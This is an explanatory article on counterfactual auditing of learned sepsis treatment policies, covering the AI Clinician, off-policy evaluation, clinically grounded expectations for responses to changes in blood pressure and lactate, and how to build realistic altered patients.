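# Counterfactual auditing of learned clinical treatment policies: testing a policy by altering simulated patient variables

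## What a learned treatment policy is and what an audit asks of it

A treatment policy is a rule that takes a patient's recorded condition and returns a recommended treatment or dose. Researchers use machine learning to derive such rules from hospital records, and much of their work concerns the fluids and drugs that intensive-care units give to patients with sepsis. Counterfactual auditing tests such a policy after training. The auditor changes one or more measurements in a patient's record, runs the policy on the original and altered versions, and checks whether the recommended dose changes as clinicians would expect. This check is useful because a policy can do well on the standard measures and still recommend less support as a patient gets worse.

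### Sepsis and its treatment

Sepsis is life-threatening organ dysfunction that occurs when the body's response to an infection goes wrong. Blood vessels widen, blood pressure drops, and less oxygen reaches the tissues. Mean arterial pressure (MAP) is the average blood pressure over a heartbeat, measured in millimetres of mercury (mmHg). Lactate is a chemical in the blood, measured in millimoles per litre (mmol/L). *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression* (2026) treats lactate as a sign that cells are short of oxygen and attributes its rise in sepsis to low blood pressure. Lactate can rise for other reasons, so a high value is a warning that needs interpreting.

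Two treatments support the circulation while antibiotics deal with the infection. Intravenous fluids make up for low blood volume, and vasopressors (drugs such as noradrenaline) raise blood pressure by narrowing the widened vessels. *Artificial intelligence in health care* (Habli, Lawton and Porter, 2020) describes the traditional sequence, in which doctors aim for a MAP above 65 mmHg, give fluid until it brings no further improvement (usually at least 30 mL per kilogram of body weight), and then start vasopressors if the shock persists. Septic shock is the severe form of sepsis. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (Ren and Liao, 2026) summarises the current international definition, under which a patient in septic shock needs vasopressors to keep MAP at 65 mmHg or more and has a lactate above 2 mmol/L despite adequate fluid. More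 than 40% of these patients die in hospital. Too much fluid can collect in the tissues and damage organs, and doctors still disagree about the right balance between the two treatments. This disagreement is a large part of why machine-learning researchers took up the problem.

### Learning a policy from records

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. The algorithm usually tries actions, collects rewards, and learns which action in each situation brings the most reward in the long run. Medical researchers can't let an algorithm experiment on patients in shock, so they use offline reinforcement learning, in which the algorithm learns only from past records of each patient's condition, treatment, and outcome.

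Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) described the AI Clinician, whose design later work followed, in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care*. They developed it on 17,083 admissions in MIMIC-III, an open database from a Boston teaching hospital, and tested it on 79,073 admissions from 128 other hospitals.

For each patient, the team extracted 48 variables, including vital signs, laboratory results, demographics and treatments received, from up to 72 hours around the onset of sepsis. They divided each record into 4-hour steps, and a clustering algorithm sorted the steps into 750 groups of similar patients. The group was the state, the policy's whole description of the patient at that step. The team divided the fluid volume given in each step into five levels, one for no fluid and four for the quartiles of the doses doctors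 had given. They did the same with the highest vasopressor dose, which made 25 possible combinations of treatments. The reward came only at the end of the record, and was +100 if the patient survived and −100 if the patient died.

The team estimated transition probabilities by counting how often patients moved from one group to another after each treatment. They left out transitions that occurred fewer than five times, so that the policy could choose only among treatments that doctors used with some regularity. They then used a standard procedure called policy iteration to find the treatment with the highest expected reward for each group. The team also excluded patients whose doctors had withdrawn treatment, because those doctors were no longer trying to maximise survival and the algorithm would have learned from their choices as if they were.

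The resulting policy favoured less fluid and more vasopressor. Patients in the test hospitals received a vasopressor 17% of the time, and the policy would have given them one 30% of the time.

An audit of a policy of this design has to account for clustering, because the policy places each new patient in the nearest of 750 groups. A modest rise in lactate may leave the patient in the same group and the dose unchanged, while a slightly larger rise may move the patient to another group and change the dose abruptly. Some of these jumps may be due to chance in how the groups were formed. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) clustered similar data into 100 groups, restarted the clustering from different random points, and found that the new policies agreed with the first on only about 26% of treatment choices.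 The AI Clinician also ignores everything before the current step, so it could recommend sudden changes in vasopressor dose that go against usual practice, as Habli and colleagues point out.

According to *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* (2026), work on sepsis has consistently kept the same data and problem definition, though recent studies generally describe the patient with continuous variables instead of clusters. In *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Sun and Tang (2025) found that nearly all the studies they listed used 4-hour steps, but their own experiments gave the best overall results with steps of one or two hours. Their policies receive a summary of the patient's past, including the doses already given. Other recent policies take in a window of several steps at once.

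### The two usual measures

The simpler way to score a policy is to compare its doses with the clinicians'. When doses are continuous, researchers usually report mean squared error, which is the squared difference between the recommended dose and the dose given, averaged over all recorded states. When the policy chooses among 25 dose combinations, they report agreement instead. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026), for example, reports how often the policy picks the clinician's action and what probability it gives that action. These measures reward imitation, so a policy that reproduced every recorded decision, good or bad, would score perfectly, while one that improved on the clinicians' decisions would lose points for each improvement.

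Off-policy evaluation is more ambitious because it uses past records to estimate how patients would have fared if a different policy had chosen their treatment. *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (Le, Voloshin and Yue, 2019) sorts the methods into importance weighting, direct methods based on regression, and doubly robust methods that combine the two.

Importance weighting gives more weight to patients whose doctors happened to act as the policy would have. Write π(a | s) for the probability that the policy chooses treatment a in state s, and b(a | s) for the probability that the clinicians do. A patient's weight w is the product, over all time steps, of π(a | s) / b(a | s). If G is the patient's total reward, the weighted estimate of the policy's value is

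V = Σ wG / Σ w,

with both sums running over patients. The trouble is the product. A policy that always recommends one fixed dose per state gives a weight of zero to every patient whose doctor departed from it even once. Gottesman and colleagues had 3,855 patients in their sepsis test set, and on average only 25 of them kept a non-zero weight under the learned policy. Those 25 were also unusual, with stays of 3.7 time steps against an average of 13. One of the estimators even ranked a policy of never giving any treatment above all the others, because the only patients who matched it were those well enough to need none.

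Komorowski and colleagues softened the AI Clinician's policy before scoring it, so that it took the recommended action 99% of the time and some other action 1% of the time. No weight is then exactly zero, but if the 1% is spread evenly over the other 24 combinations, a single disagreement still shrinks a patient's weight by a factor of about 2,400 relative to agreement. With this method, they estimated a median value of 56.9 for the clinicians' policy and 84.5 for the AI policy, on a scale from −100 to +100. These values can be roughly converted to mortality rates with a calculation like the one Gottesman and colleagues use. With the AI Clinician's discount factor of 0.99 per step and stays of about 14 steps, 56.9 corresponds to a mortality near 17%, close to the 16.4% recorded in the test hospitals. A value of 84.5 corresponds to a mortality below 2%, which is hard to believe for any way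 of giving fluids and vasopressors.

In a 2019 reply to critics, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care*, Komorowski and colleagues accepted that the weighting favours a no-drug policy by keeping only the healthiest patients. They argued that their own policy did not benefit in this way, because it recommends more vasopressor than doctors gave. That is a fair answer to this criticism, but the few patients whose treatment matches a policy throughout can be untypical even when the policy does not lean towards no treatment, as the 25 short stays show.

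Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE), which Le and colleagues introduced, avoids the weights. It is a direct method and works with a function Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after giving treatment a in state s and following the policy from then on. The calculation starts from an arbitrary Q. For each recorded step, with state sₜ, treatment aₜ, reward rₜ and next state sₜ₊₁, it forms a target

yₜ = rₜ + γ Q(sₜ₊₁, π(sₜ₊₁)),

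where γ is the discount factor. An ordinary regression then fits a new Q whose values at the recorded pairs (sₜ, aₜ) come as close as possible to these targets, and the cycle repeats with the new Q. After enough rounds, the average of Q(s, π(s)) over the patients' first states is the estimated value of the policy. Every record contributes, which makes FQE far steadier than importance weighting. The price is that when the policy recommends a dose doctors seldom gave to such patients, the value of that dose is whatever the regression extrapolates.

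Recent practice is to run several estimators side by side. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) reports four, including FQE and weighted importance sampling. Agreement between them is only limited reassurance, because all four use the same records and an unrecorded reason for treatment can bias them all. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), a study of clot-preventing treatment in a registry of 129,000 stroke patients, shows how much the methods can differ. The effective sample size for importance weighting was 0.21%, too low to use those estimators. Values read directly from a learned Q-function were 5 to 131 times larger than FQE's. FQE was the least problematic choice left, and under standard practice it showed a small improvement over current care, of 0.0069 (95% interval 0.0001 to 0.014). As its title indicates,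 the study attributes such gains to confounding, in which a factor that affects both the choice of treatment and the outcome makes the treatment look better or worse than it is.

Better estimators would still not show how a policy responds when one chosen patient variable changes and the rest stay fixed. Squared error, importance weighting and FQE all evaluate the policy only at recorded states, since even FQE's target uses the policy's dose at the next recorded state. In hospital records, lactate, blood pressure and earlier doses tend to move together, so a policy that responds to lactate and a policy that mostly repeats the last dose can recommend nearly the same treatment for every patient on file. They would then have nearly the same error and FQE value. Raising lactate alone would reveal the difference, because it would mainly affect the first policy's dose.

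A policy's behavior can also look sensible when its estimated value is uncertain. *Evaluating Offline Reinforcement Learning for Vasopressor Management in the ICU* trained policies by three techniques, and the policies from all three gave more vasopressor at lower MAP, as a clinician would hope. The confidence intervals for their estimated values overlapped, so off-policy evaluation could not show which was best.

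### Changing the patient and comparing the doses

In 2018, Gottesman and colleagues included this question in a list of ways to interrogate a policy: "do changing the inputs change the recommendation in expected ways?" An audit turns that question into a test with a definite result.

Let π be the policy, which stays fixed throughout, and let s be the state of a recorded patient. The auditor constructs an altered state s′ by a perturbation, a deliberate change to one or more of the variables in s. The policy's response is

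Δ = π(s′) − π(s).

Before running the audit, the auditor states what response they expect on clinical grounds. This may be a direction (Δ should be positive), a size (Δ should fall within a given range) or an absence of change (Δ should stay within a small tolerance of zero). The audit then compares Δ with that expectation, either for each patient or on average over many patients.

In an invented case, a patient has a MAP of 60 mmHg and a lactate of 2.5 mmol/L, and the policy recommends noradrenaline at 0.10 micrograms per kilogram per minute. The auditor raises the lactate to 6 and changes nothing else, and the recommendation falls to 0.06, so Δ is −0.04. If the stated expectation was that the dose should not fall, the policy has failed for this patient. Ren and Liao tested two sepsis policies in a similar way in 2026, and the policy with the lower error and better FQE value was the one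 that cut treatment as lactate rose.

How the auditor calculates Δ depends on the policy's outputs and inputs. A sepsis policy recommends both fluids and vasopressors, so Δ has two parts, which can have opposite signs. If the policy picks one of 25 dose combinations, the auditor must convert each choice back into doses before subtracting, because the numbers 1 to 25 are only labels. If the policy gives probabilities instead of a single dose, the auditor must compare either the average doses or the whole distributions. And if the policy receives a window of several time steps, the auditor must decide whether to change only the latest value or all of them, because a patient whose lactate has just jumped to 6 is different from one whose lactate has been 6 for a day.

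A doctor would normally review such a recommendation before treating the patient, but this review protects the patient only partly. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, gave 86 intensive-care doctors written cases and asked them to prescribe. For the same patients, doctors who saw a suggestion from the AI Clinician chose fluid rates that differed on average by 90 mL per hour from those of doctors who saw none.

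In this field, "counterfactual" refers to two different questions that are easily confused. An audit of the kind defined here tests what the policy would recommend if the patient's measurements were different. Because the policy is a computer program, the auditor can run it on the altered measurements, s′, and get an exact answer that anyone with the program can reproduce. This requires no outcome data, no assumptions about why doctors treated patients as they did, and no understanding of the program's inner workings.

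The other question, which off-policy evaluation tries to answer, is what would have happened to a patient under a different treatment. No one can observe that, because each patient received only the treatment on record. Researchers have to infer the answer from other patients, and the inference is valid only if the records contain everything that influenced both the doctors' choices and the outcomes. Sicker patients receive more aggressive treatment and also die more often, so an analysis that doesn't fully account for how sick they were can make a helpful drug look harmful. Gottesman and colleagues stress that no statistical test can confirm that the records are this complete, so researchers have to argue for it from clinical knowledge.

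An exact Δ therefore describes the policy but not what the altered dose would do to a patient. That effect is harder to know, yet the auditor has to make assumptions about it when setting the expected response. For example, expecting vasopressor dose to rise as MAP falls assumes something about what vasopressors do for patients, and that assumption is only as reliable as the trials and physiology behind it.

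In an audit, the auditor first states the expected response to each perturbation and builds altered patients who could plausibly exist. The auditor then runs the fixed policy on the original and altered patients and scores the differences in its recommendations. If the policy fails, the auditor looks for the cause in the data, inputs or training, and the developers repair the policy and resubmit it for testing. Finally, the auditor can simulate the patient's reaction to each recommended dose to see the effects of the policy's responses over hours or days.

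## Deciding what a sensible response would be

Clinical advice is usually too vague to test a policy against. "Treat low blood pressure promptly" is sound, but no single dose would prove that a policy had ignored it. To turn such advice into a testable statement, the auditor has to specify the variable that changes, its range, the patients covered, and the doses that would count as wrong. Most of these statements take one of four forms.

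The commonest gives a direction. If MAP falls and everything else stays the same, the policy should recommend no less vasopressor. If Δ is the change in vasopressor dose and ε is a difference too small to matter at the bedside, the policy fails when

Δ < −ε.

The auditor requires only that the dose not fall, rather than that it rise, because the policy may already be giving its highest dose, and because a patient whose MAP falls from 90 to 80 mmHg still has ample blood pressure. However, a policy that ignores MAP completely will always pass this test. To catch such a policy, the auditor can also require a minimum dose increase when a response is clearly needed, such as 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute when MAP drops from 70 to 50 mmHg.

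A limit restricts the dose itself, so the auditor doesn't need the original patient for comparison. For example, the policy should never recommend its maximum vasopressor dose when the MAP is above 95. Limits also suit hazard scenarios, such as the four that researchers wrote for the AI Clinician. The limit should not require a dose of zero at that pressure. The MAP may be that high only because the patient is already on a vasopressor, and stopping the drug at once could lower it sharply.

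Some changes should produce no response. Suppose the policy's inputs include a flag that shows whether an arterial catheter or an arm cuff measured the blood pressure. If the MAP is the same, switching the flag should change the dose by no more than ε. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026), the main international guidelines on sepsis, suggest either method but advise a catheter for patients on intermediate or high vasopressor doses. Catheters and high doses therefore go together in hospital records, and a policy could learn to give more drug because of the catheter. This kind of test works best with variables like the flag, which correlate with the dose but have no medical bearing on it. Laboratory values are riskier choices. Ren and Liao used creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, which some doctors would consider when giving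 fluids.

The last form applies when several signs worsen together, and it requires a response at least as strong as the response to any one of them alone, because a combination of signs marks a sicker patient. Suppose lowering MAP from 68 to 58 raises the recommended dose by 0.06, and raising lactate from 2 to 5 mmol/L raises it by 0.01. If the auditor makes both changes at once, the dose should rise by at least 0.06, the larger of the two separate responses. *Hour-1 Sepsis Bundle* (De Pascale, Cutuli and colleagues, 2026) cites a large study in which patients with low blood pressure and a lactate above 4 mmol/L died more often, regardless of how their lactate changed over the following hours. Clinical knowledge is not precise enough to say that the joint response should exceed the sum of the separate ones.

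### Blood pressure and the 65 mmHg target

Blood pressure ought to be the easier of the two main variables, because vasopressors act on it directly. Organs such as the brain and kidneys can keep their own blood flow steady over a range of pressures, but below a MAP of about 60 mmHg, flow falls as pressure falls. *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026), the full 2026 guideline, recommends an initial target of 65 mmHg over higher targets, a strong recommendation based on moderate-certainty evidence. The target is the same as in the 2021 edition, but the panel added that nobody can hold MAP at exactly 65, so doctors should aim for a reasonable range, such as within 5 mmHg.

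The main trial behind the target, SEPSISPAM, compared a MAP of 65–70 with one of 80–85 in patients with septic shock. Mortality did not differ, and patients in the higher group had more atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. These results support a minimum pressure and give no reason to raise pressure far above it.

For a patient on full treatment, a policy that recommends less vasopressor as MAP falls from 65 to 50 mmHg is therefore very hard to defend, but one that holds the dose steady at a MAP of 63 mmHg may well be right. Ordinary care would fail a stricter rule. Nielsen, Zeng and colleagues (2018), in *38th International Symposium on Intensive Care and Emergency Medicine*, examined 5,922 admissions for severe shock from widened blood vessels in the MIMIC-III database. Only 3% of the patients stayed above 65 mmHg throughout their intensive care stay, and only 16% stayed above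 55.

Age complicates the rule further. In the 65 trial, doctors in British intensive-care units treated patients aged 65 or older with either usual care or permissive hypotension, a MAP target of 60–65 mmHg. The permissive group received less vasopressor. Among the 2,463 patients analysed, 41.0% of the permissive group and 43.8% of the usual-care group had died at 90 days, as Prescott and colleagues report. The difference in deaths could be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval ran from 6.75 percentage points in favour of the lower target to 1.05 against it. When the guideline panel pooled trial results for this age group, however, lower targets were associated with fewer deaths (relative risk 0.89, 95% interval 0.81 to 0.98). The 2026 edition adds a conditional recommendation, based on low-certainty evidence, for an initial range of 60–65 mmHg in patients aged 65 or older with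 septic shock.

A policy that leaves the dose unchanged for a 75-year-old with a MAP of 62 is therefore consistent with current guidance, although it would have failed a strict test written from the 2021 edition. For such patients, the auditor should accept either a dose increase or no change when MAP is between 60 and 65, and require an increase only below 60. The trial does not support going lower still, because patients in the permissive group averaged 67 mmHg, compared with 73 in usual care, and few of its results come from people who stayed near 60. In *What place for pragmatic RCTs in intensive care?*, Singer and Vincent (2026) criticize all three large trials of MAP targets. They argue that none came close to keeping patients at the intended pressures, and that all used a single target for people with and without long-standing high blood pressure.

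Chronic hypertension (long-standing high blood pressure) is the usual exception to the 65 mmHg target, because organs used to a high pressure are thought to need more of it to keep their blood supply. In SEPSISPAM, the share of patients with chronic hypertension who needed dialysis was 10.5 percentage points lower at the higher target. *Optimizing Mean Arterial Pressure Targets for Septic Shock Patients With Chronic Hypertension*, a 2025 review, concludes that a higher MAP may protect these patients' kidneys.

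The evidence on survival gives less support to making an exception for patients with chronic hypertension. *Optimal target blood pressure in elderly with septic shock (OPTPRESS) trial*, the protocol for a Japanese trial, sets out the hypothesis that older patients, who tend to have high blood pressure in daily life, would benefit from a target of 80–85 mmHg. The investigators stopped the trial early, after 518 patients, because more people were dying in the higher-target group. Singer and Vincent suspect the extra vasopressor was to blame. In the 65 trial, patients with chronic hypertension did better with the lower target, though Smith, who summarised the trial for the website JournalFeed, warned that this could be a chance result. *Optimal target blood pressure in critically ill adult patients with vasodilatory shock*, which pools three trials, gives a relative risk of death of 1.10 with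 higher targets in chronic hypertension (95% interval 0.98 to 1.24), so there was no clear difference. If a patient with chronic hypertension has a MAP of 70, the auditor has no good grounds for failing a policy, whether or not it raises the dose.

Brain injury is an exception because swelling can raise the pressure inside the skull. The pressure that drives blood through the brain is roughly MAP minus the skull pressure. With a normal skull pressure of about 10 mmHg, a MAP of 65 leaves 55. If swelling raises the skull pressure to 25, the same MAP leaves only 40. Neither of the two MAP recommendations in the 2026 edition gives a separate target for these patients, so the auditor should get one from brain injury specialists or leave the patients out. A policy can't make this exception if the diagnosis isn't one of its inputs.

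### Why lactate rises

Cells break glucose down into pyruvate (glycolysis), and when they have enough oxygen they burn much of the pyruvate for energy. Some pyruvate turns into lactate even in healthy people. De Pascale and colleagues put daily production at about 1,500 mmol, which the liver and kidneys clear, keeping the blood level near 1 mmol/L. According to Müller, Radej and colleagues (2023), in *Lactate*, the level can rise because cells make more pyruvate or burn less of it, or because the body clears less lactate.

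Poor tissue perfusion (too little blood flow) can raise lactate by leaving cells short of oxygen. These cells can't burn pyruvate, so they convert it to lactate, which lets glycolysis continue and supply a little energy. Doctors worry most about this cause of high lactate in shock, and better blood flow can correct it.

Adrenaline speeds up glycolysis, so muscle cells make pyruvate faster than they can burn it, even with plenty of oxygen, and the surplus becomes lactate. The adrenaline may come from the patient's stress response or from an infusion, and inhaled asthma drugs that act on the same receptors have a similar effect. Müller and colleagues believe this mechanism is probably the main source of lactate early in septic shock, and cite several studies that found normal or slightly raised muscle oxygen levels in such patients. Adrenaline is also a vasopressor, which the 2026 panel suggests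 adding when noradrenaline and vasopressin have not raised MAP enough. A policy that raised the adrenaline dose whenever lactate rose could therefore push lactate higher still. An auditor would not see this in a policy that expresses all vasopressors as a single noradrenaline-equivalent dose.

Lactate can also build up because the liver removes it too slowly. *Lactate kinetics in sepsis and septic shock* (Chertoff, Chisum and colleagues, 2015) describes a study of septic patients after 24 hours of treatment. Those whose lactate was still high produced about as much of it as those with normal levels, but cleared it more slowly. Severe liver failure also slows clearance, and sepsis may slow it to a lesser degree in a previously healthy liver.

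An experiment on sheep shows that lactate can differ widely without a clear difference in the need for vasopressor. Hernández, Tapia and colleagues (2016), in *Effects of dexmedetomidine and esmolol on systemic hemodynamics and exogenous lactate clearance*, gave 18 sheep a bacterial toxin to induce septic shock. Six then received esmolol, which blocks some of adrenaline's effects, six received dexmedetomidine, which dampens the stress response, and six received neither. At the end, average lactate was 4.5 mmol/L in the esmolol group and 9.2 in the untreated group, and the esmolol group cleared an injected dose of lactate about three times as fast. Blood flow through the liver and noradrenaline requirements did not differ significantly, so a policy that set noradrenaline by lactate would have treated these animals very differently without good reason. However, the groups were small and the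 toxin only imitates an infection.

Other causes of high lactate include thiamine deficiency, seizures, and drugs such as metformin. A normal lactate can also mislead. Müller and colleagues cite a study in which septic patients on long-term beta-blockers, the drug family that includes esmolol, arrived at hospital with lower lactate than other septic patients. A low reading in such a patient is therefore weaker evidence that circulation is adequate.

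### What guidelines and trials support when lactate is high

The rule "higher lactate, more vasopressor" has published support. Deulkar, Singam and colleagues (2024), in *Lactate Monitoring in Intensive Care*, write that a persistently high or rising lactate in sepsis indicates poor perfusion and a need for more treatment, such as fluids and vasopressors. The same review lists liver disease, thiamine deficiency and certain medicines as causes of high lactate that are unrelated to perfusion. Chertoff and colleagues, however, think that once blood pressure and cardiac output have recovered, further attempts to normalise lactate by the usual means are likely to do harm.

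The 2026 guideline panel considers the two treatments separately. For fluids, it suggests, with low certainty, usually giving at least 30 mL/kg within three hours. A raised lactate can be one of the signs of poor perfusion that call for this volume. The older lactate threshold for giving fluids was 4 mmol/L, but Prescott and colleagues now advise doctors to consider fluids between 2 and 4 mmol/L as well. After the first volume, the panel suggests measuring lactate repeatedly to guide treatment, again with low certainty, but says doctors should not simply continue fluids until lactate is normal. If perfusion is still poor, the panel accepts either a generous or a restrictive approach to further fluid.

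The 2026 edition bases the decision to start vasopressors on blood pressure. The panel keeps the traditional order of fluids first, on very low-certainty evidence, but allows both at once in unstable shock. If the heart is pumping weakly and perfusion remains poor despite adequate fluids and blood pressure, the panel suggests an inotrope, a drug that strengthens the heartbeat. Most sepsis policies can recommend only fluids and vasopressors, so they can't recommend the best response to some high lactates.

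Trials of lactate as a guide to treatment have tested whole strategies. Deulkar and colleagues describe a trial in which doctors tried to cut lactate by 20% every two hours for the first eight hours of intensive care, and fewer patients died in hospital. That is evidence for paying attention to lactate early, but it doesn't show that vasopressor was the right treatment, because the doctors could use several treatments to reach the goal. The ANDROMEDA-SHOCK trial compared lactate with capillary refill time, which is the time a pressed fingertip takes to regain its colour. Patients whose treatment followed capillary refill had less organ dysfunction after 72 hours, and De Pascale and colleagues also report a trend towards fewer deaths. A second trial, ANDROMEDA-SHOCK-2, found that a personalised strategy based on capillary refill did better than standard care on a combined measure of death,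 organ support and time in hospital.

Trials also haven't settled how to divide treatment between fluids and vasopressors. In CLOVERS, restricting fluid and starting vasopressors earlier made no difference to mortality compared with liberal fluid use. In ARISE FLUIDS, one group started vasopressors after a median of 0.4 hours and the other after 1.4 hours, and the early group received over a litre less fluid in the first day. The groups did not differ in days spent alive and out of hospital, though fluid on the lungs was less common with early vasopressors. So if a perturbation makes a patient plainly sicker, the auditor can expect the policy to increase fluids or vasopressors, but can't fairly require one rather than the other.

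For lactate alone, the expectation is therefore more modest. The policy should not cut vasopressor when lactate rises and MAP is at or below target, because none of the common causes of a high lactate is a reason to let blood pressure fall. Even this rule has exceptions. If a patient is on adrenaline, the drug may be what is raising the lactate. At a MAP of 85, a very high vasopressor dose may be reducing blood flow to the gut, and a doctor could reasonably lower it.

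### Two patients with a lactate of 5

Two invented patients with septic shock are both 58 years old. Each has a MAP of 66 mmHg on noradrenaline at 0.10 µg/kg/min, has already received 30 mL/kg of fluid, and has a lactate of 5 mmol/L.

Patient A has cold, mottled skin, a capillary refill time of 5 seconds and very low urine output. A's liver tests are normal. Patient B has severe cirrhosis (scarring of the liver) and a lactate that has stayed near 5 for two days. B's skin is warm, capillary refill takes 2 seconds, and urine output is normal.

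The auditor copies each patient, changing only the lactate to 2, which for B means a level of 2 for the whole two days. For A, the policy should recommend more support at 5 than at 2. Either more fluids or more vasopressor is acceptable, since the initial fluid is complete and the trials found neither approach better. For B, neither dose should change by more than ε, because the signs of perfusion are good and the liver accounts for the lactate. The same would be true if the cause were a large dose of an inhaled asthma drug. The expectation would change if B's skin turned cold, since people with cirrhosis can also have poor perfusion.

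Now suppose the policy receives MAP, age, past treatment and only the latest lactate value, but nothing about the skin, urine or liver. A and B then have identical inputs, so the policy must give them the same dose and can't meet both expectations, however well it was trained. The auditor can discover this before running anything by comparing the expectations with the list of inputs. For such a policy, the only fair test on lactate is one that holds for both patients, which is that the vasopressor dose should not fall.

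### Grading expectations and recording disagreement

Some of these expectations are much better founded than others, so the auditor should grade each one before using it. The guideline panel's method is a good model. Prescott and colleagues rate the strength of each recommendation, as strong or conditional, separately from the certainty of the evidence. For example, they strongly recommend giving antibiotics within an hour in septic shock, although the evidence for doing so has very low certainty. A pass-or-fail test is a rigid performance measure, and they warn that conditional recommendations are less suitable for such measures.

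The source's grade is only a starting point for grading the expectation, because the expectation usually goes further than the source. A trial that compares MAP targets of 65 and 80 mmHg does not test how much the dose should change when one reading falls by 10 mmHg. If the inference from the source to the expectation relies on undisputed physiology, the auditor can keep the source's grade. Otherwise, the auditor should lower it.

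Observational evidence deserves particular caution because confounding by severity of illness is enough to link low blood pressure with death. *Association between time to target mean arterial pressure and 90-day mortality*, a later analysis of the OPTPRESS trial, links time spent below various MAP thresholds, particularly those from 65 to 80 mmHg, with mortality. Yet patients randomly assigned to higher pressure in the same trial died more often, so the link alone does not justify a higher target.

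Three grades of expectation are enough for most audits. If an expectation is firm, every failure counts and needs an explanation. If it is provisional, the auditor reports how often the policy fails and looks for a pattern. If it is open, there is no pass mark, and the auditor only describes what the policy does. The table applies these grades to the cases above, using the 2026 edition.

| Change to the patient | Expected response | Basis | Grade |
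|---|---|---|---|
| MAP falls from 65 to 50 | No less vasopressor | Strong recommendation for a target of 65, moderate certainty; undisputed physiology | Firm |
| MAP falls from 65 to 61, age 65 or over | A rise or no change | Conditional recommendation, low certainty | Provisional |
| Lactate rises before initial fluids, perfusion poor | No less fluid | Conditional recommendation, low certainty | Provisional |
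| Lactate rises, MAP at target, no adrenaline | No less vasopressor | Inference from the causes of raised lactate | Provisional |
| Lactate rises, MAP at target, cause unknown | More vasopressor | Reviews disagree; the panel ties vasopressors to blood pressure | Open |
| MAP falls from 75 to 70, chronic hypertension | More vasopressor | Possible kidney benefit, no clear survival benefit | Open |

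Clinicians then judge the expectations without seeing any of the policy's recommendations. Each clinician reviews a set of original and altered patients alone and answers "raise", "keep", "lower" or "cannot say", separately for fluids and vasopressors, with a short reason. The auditor can use the panel's voting rule, which required at least 75% of eligible members to vote and at least 80% to agree. New statements that missed these thresholds were reworded and voted on again, up to two more times.

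If seven of ten intensive-care doctors would keep Patient B's vasopressor dose, two would raise it and one would lower it, agreement falls short of 80%. The expectation of no change then becomes open unless a reworded version wins more support. The auditor keeps the first vote on file either way. Where evidence was thin, the guideline panel similarly published what its members do in practice. For example, some doctors use methylene blue when shock resists other treatment. SCCM reports that 69% of panellists never or almost never use it as a rescue therapy and 23% sometimes do. Recording votes in this way lets the auditor later check whether the policy's odd responses occur in cases where doctors also disagree.

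Claims based on a small panel should be modest. If eight out of ten doctors agree, the 95% confidence interval for agreement among all such doctors runs from about 44% to 97%. Agreement also can't replace evidence, so votes alone should never raise an expectation's grade. The hypothesis tested in OPTPRESS, for example, was reasonable, but the trial did not support it.

Finally, the auditor dates the list, notes the guideline edition behind each entry, and closes the list to changes before the first run. The edition matters because advice can reverse: the 2012 edition favoured a higher MAP target for older patients, the 2026 edition favours a lower one, and the MIMIC-III records date from 2001 to 2012. Closing the list matters most for lactate, which has so many possible causes that a clinician who already knows the policy's dose can find a plausible reason for almost any response.

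## Building an altered patient who could exist

A policy will return a dose for any list of numbers of the right length, even one that describes no possible patient. If the auditor lowers MAP to 50 mmHg and changes nothing else, the altered patient's average blood pressure may be below the lowest pressure in the same heartbeat, which is impossible. The resulting dose is poor evidence of how the policy would treat a real patient with low blood pressure. The auditor therefore checks every altered patient before running the audit, starting with simple arithmetic and then considering the patient's other measurements and history, and how the hospital collected the data.

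### Converting to clinical units

Many recent policies receive standardised values, or z-scores. A z-score is the measurement minus the average in the training data, divided by the standard deviation (SD). An auditor who plans a sweep (a series of perturbations that moves a variable through a range in steps) in z-scores can easily leave the possible range. Ren and Liao moved lactate through 15 equally spaced levels from z = −2 to z = +5 and called this the physiological range. To convert a level back to mmol/L,

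lactate = mean + z × SD.

With an illustrative mean of 2.7 and SD of 2.2, z = −2 gives 2.7 − 4.4 = −1.7 mmol/L and the next level, z = −1.5, gives −0.6, both of which are impossible. The third level gives 0.5, which is low but possible, and the highest gives 13.7, which does occur in severe shock. The lowest level matters most because Ren and Liao report the response at every other level as a percentage change from the response at the lowest.

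Real figures lead to the same conclusion. Pradhan, Haug and Abu Hussein (2025), in *Potential source of bias in AI models*, studied 15,601 sepsis patients in MIMIC-IV, the successor to MIMIC-III. The median first-day lactate was 2.2 mmol/L, with the middle half of patients between 1.5 and 3.5. A log-normal curve with roughly those quartiles has a mean of 2.7 and an SD of 1.8, so z = −2 falls at about −1.0. A value at z = −2 is positive only if the SD is less than half the mean, and a few very high lactates can push the SD above half the mean.

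Some pipelines take the logarithm of lactate before standardising it. Code posted with PhysioNet's 2012 competition, *Predicting Mortality of ICU Patients*, uses log(0.1 + lactate). On that scale, the MIMIC-IV quartiles correspond to a mean of about 0.83 and an SD of about 0.60. The bottom of the sweep then converts to a believable 0.6 mmol/L, but the top converts to 46. The AI Clinician's data preparation deletes any lactate above 30 as an error. Ren and Liao describe standardisation without a logarithm, so the first conversion more likely applies to their sweep.

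It is safer to choose the levels in mmol/L, for example 1, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12, and then convert them with the mean and SD stored with the policy. *Personalized Counterfactual Framework* (2025), which simulates changes in readings from wearable devices, converts every simulated value back to raw units and clips it to realistic bounds. Clipping prevents impossible values but can hide a badly chosen sweep. With a lower bound of 0.3 mmol/L, the two lowest levels in Ren and Liao's sweep would both be set to 0.3 and produce identical patients.

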